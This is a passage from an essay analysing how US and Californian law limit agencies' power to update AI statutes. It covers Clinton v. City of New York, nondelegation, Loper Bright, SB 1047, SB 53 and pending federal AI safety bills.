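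In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down the cancellation power by six votes to three. The Constitution requires both Houses of Congress to pass the same text and present it to the President, who must sign or veto the whole bill. The Court held that Clinton had in effect amended two statutes by repealing part of each, and that nothing in the Constitution authorises a President "to enact, to amend, or to repeal statutes".

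Congress had agreed to the arrangement in advance, but its consent made no difference because only a constitutional amendment can change the procedure for amending statutes. In Britain, by contrast, a Henry VIII clause rests entirely on Parliament's consent. The EU treaties protect only the "essential elements" of a law from delegated amendment, while the American rule protects the whole text, even a number that everyone agrees is out of date.

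Justice Kennedy accepted that the Act would tend to restrain spending, but wrote, "Failure of political will does not justify unconstitutional remedies." He would presumably have given the same answer to the argument that Congress is too slow to legislate on AI.

### Suspending and waiving

The government had pointed to old trade laws that let presidents suspend statutory provisions or bring them into effect. An 1890 Act exempted sugar, coffee and other goods from import duties, but required the President to suspend the exemption for any country that charged unreasonable duties on American farm products. The Court considered this power different because the suspension depended on something that happened after Congress passed the Act, the President had to act once it happened, and he was carrying out Congress's policy rather than his own.

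An 1866 law that the Court also discussed is a closer precedent for AI legislation. It restricted imports of foreign cattle, but let the President declare the restrictions inoperative if the imports would not endanger American herds. An AI statute could similarly provide that a testing duty ends when an agency finds that models of a certain kind cannot cause serious harm.

Many modern statutes go further and let agencies waive a provision or "forbear" from applying it. The health funding law in *Clinton* let states apply for waivers, and nobody in the case objected to that. Since 1996 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has had to forbear from applying a provision of the Communications Act to a telecoms company, or a class of them, if it finds that the provision is not needed to keep charges fair or protect consumers, and that forbearance is in the public interest.

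The most extreme example is the REAL ID Act of 2005, which lets the Secretary of Homeland Security waive any law the Secretary considers an obstacle to building border barriers quickly. When the Secretary waived about twenty laws for a fence in Arizona, environmental groups argued that this was the kind of repeal the Supreme Court had forbidden. In 2007 a federal judge disagreed, because the Secretary had not changed the text of any law and the laws still applied to everything except the fence. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

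That reasoning works well for a single fence but less well for a permanent waiver that covers everyone, which has the same effect as repeal even though the text stays in place. In *Clinton*, the majority considered the practical effect of the cancellations as well as their legal form. Justice Scalia, dissenting, saw no real difference between letting a President cancel an item and letting him decide whether to spend the money.

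The safest waiver power for AI would be narrow and temporary, with conditions set by Congress. An American version of Britain's planned sandboxes could let an agency exempt a few supervised companies from a statutory duty. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in 2025, proposed waivers of agency regulations only, which largely avoids the constitutional problem.

### What Congress can leave to an agency

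The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the Supreme Court says Congress can't delegate it. In practice, Congress can give an agency a lot of discretion if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. According to *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, the Court has struck down only two statutes for lacking one, both in 1935. One let the President approve codes of conduct for whole industries, with almost no standards to guide his decisions.

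The latest major challenge concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. Telecoms companies pay for it, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the amount. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. The Court asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy that the agency must follow and the limits of its power.

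The statute describes the services the fund should support as an "evolving level", which the FCC must revise as technology advances. The challengers said this let the FCC redefine its own job. The Court replied that a fixed definition, such as a landline in every home, would have become obsolete long ago. The FCC could support new services only if they were essential, widely used and affordable.

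Congress can therefore tell an agency to keep up with technology if it also states the goal. "Keep pace with AI" would be a weak principle by itself. But the Court has accepted a power to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", so it would probably accept a power to set a compute threshold at the level needed to protect the public from cyber attacks. The Court expects more guidance from Congress when a power affects the whole economy, as AI regulation might come to do.

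A private company helps the FCC calculate the payments. The Court allowed this because the FCC has the final say. It contrasted this arrangement with a 1930s statute it had struck down, which let some coal producers set wages and hours for the others. An AI statute could probably use private testing firms in the same way, as long as a government agency could overrule them.

### Who decides what the statute means

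For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research* notes that the majority in that case cited *Loper Bright* when it read the FCC's powers narrowly, even though the FCC won.

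Between 2002 and 2024 the FCC repeatedly changed its mind about whether broadband belonged in the legal category of services regulated like telephones, and courts accepted both answers. In January 2025 a federal appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to decide the question itself, and ruled that broadband did not belong in that category. If an agency tried to fit AI agents into a definition written for chatbots, a court could likewise reject its reading.

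Congress can reduce the risk by expressly giving an agency the job of defining a term, which *Loper Bright* still allows. For decisions of great economic or political importance, the Court also wants clear authorisation from Congress. This requirement resembles the British rulings on legal aid and protest, and makes vague, general wording a poor basis for a major new power.

### Old definitions in California and New York

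The federal limits on Congress do not apply to state legislatures, which work under their own constitutions. California let agencies do less and less as its AI legislation developed.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, initially applied to models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. According to an analysis by a state Assembly committee, amendments would have let a new Frontier Model Division update the definition from 2027. The final bill gave this job to the state's Government Operations Agency, which would have had to set the amount of computation by regulation by 1 January 2027 and update it every year. If the agency missed the deadline, the original figure would have continued to apply. Because the bill referred to whatever number the agency chose, the agency would have changed the threshold without editing the statute.

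Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, quoted in a later California Assembly analysis, he wrote that any effective framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". The bill was meant to do this for the compute threshold, but Newsom's larger objection was that it focused on a model's size and cost rather than how people used it.

The law he signed the following year, SB 53, is less flexible on this point. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*. An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to the California Assembly, legislators removed that power and instead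 required the Department of Technology to write an annual report.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend "whether and how to update" the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to a California Legislature analysis. It must consider, among other things, whether a company could tell before it starts training that the law will apply. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* confirms that only the Legislature can adopt a change.

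This can be slow. If the threshold became useless in February 2027, just after the first report, the department might not recommend a new figure until January 2028. If legislators passed it that autumn, it would normally take effect in January 2029, almost two years after the problem arose. They could act sooner without waiting for a report, but nothing requires them to respond to one.

The department may soon make its first recommendations. On 18 November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight", but it isn't clear whether these include the definitions.

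California has a reasonable case for caution. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and colleagues argue that legislating too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. On that view, the annual report is useful even in years when nothing changes. But collecting evidence about the threshold is only worthwhile if someone acts on it.

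New York's RAISE Act now follows much the same model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The Act created an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, but the office could change a figure set in the Act only if the Act expressly allowed it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the Act with laws in California and Illinois that also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

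### What the federal bills leave to an agency

Congress has not yet passed a comparable law. In June, two House members proposed a framework that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the three main bills now under discussion would all leave stronger state laws in place. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but the bills differ in which decisions they leave to the regulator. The table also includes two proposals from the AI company Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

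| Proposal | What officials would decide |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | How to evaluate models and whether to block one, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Whether to license each advanced model before its release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Safety standards, whether to block a release, and how fast capabilities may grow |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Whether a risk is imminent and catastrophic enough for the government to act |
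| Amodei's November outline | Which training is too risky to allow |

The SAFE AI Act would delegate the most. Its sponsors announced it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), and a full draft followed in early December. The Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

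These are some of the biggest decisions in AI policy, so a developer would probably argue that Congress had not given enough guidance. Given the Supreme Court's record, that argument would probably fail, as long as the final text specifies what the bounds are meant to prevent. Under *Loper Bright*, the developer would have a stronger argument that a particular rule went beyond the words of the statute.

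Even with delegation, the SAFE AI Act would take time to put into effect. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt AI development almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months later. Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them, and companies often sue afterwards. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

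Anthropic's draft, which leaked in October, would give officials much less discretion. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that the draft would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this could make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is today. A tight limit gives courts a clear standard to enforce, but an agency might have to wait until a danger was obvious before acting.

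Amodei had already complained about slow institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Congress could easily write that waiting period into the statute, but somebody would still have to decide which models were "much stronger", and an agency could update that test more easily than Congress.

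### The imagined orders in Washington and Sacramento

Suppose Congress passed the imagined AI Act. No agency could make the threshold order as drafted, because it replaces 10²⁶ with 10²⁵ in the text of section 2. Congress could get the same result by writing the section differently:

> 2. "Covered model" means a model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or another number that the Secretary sets by rule as necessary to protect the public from attacks on essential services.

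The Secretary could then choose 10²⁵ without amending the statute. California's SB 1047 would have allowed much the same change, but with less effect. The bill would still have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and a model trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ operations probably costs much less. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology could only recommend the lower figure, and most of the duties would still apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

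The scope order adds agents that operate software, accounts or payments to a schedule in the Act. The Controlled Substances Act is a close precedent in US federal law. It lists banned and restricted drugs, and lets the Attorney General add others by rule if they meet its criteria. The updated lists appear in federal regulations. In 1991 the Supreme Court upheld a power to add drugs temporarily to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, even though people could go to prison for offences involving those drugs. Congress could let an agency list new kinds of AI system in the same way if it said what makes a system dangerous enough to list.

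California's agencies could not make the scope order under either law. SB 1047 would have let an agency update only the amounts of computation. SB 53 has the department report on three definitions, which depend on computation and revenue rather than on what a system does. The department could mention AI agents in its report, but legislators would need to write any new duties for those agents.

Congress would have to enact most of the new-power order, which lets a regulator halt training and creates a five-year prison sentence. Congress must set the sentence itself, though it can let an agency specify the conduct to be punished. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld a statute that made it a crime to break the Agriculture Secretary's rules on forest reserves, because the statute itself set the penalty. An agency that claimed a power to halt training under a statute's general words about safety would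 probably lose in court. The SAFE AI Act avoids that problem by expressly providing for emergency halts.

In California, too, a power of this kind needs a bill. At the start of December, Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator proposed one that would set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Bonta could not have imposed those limits by regulation even if legislators had kept the Attorney General's power in SB 53, because that power covered only which developers were subject to the law.
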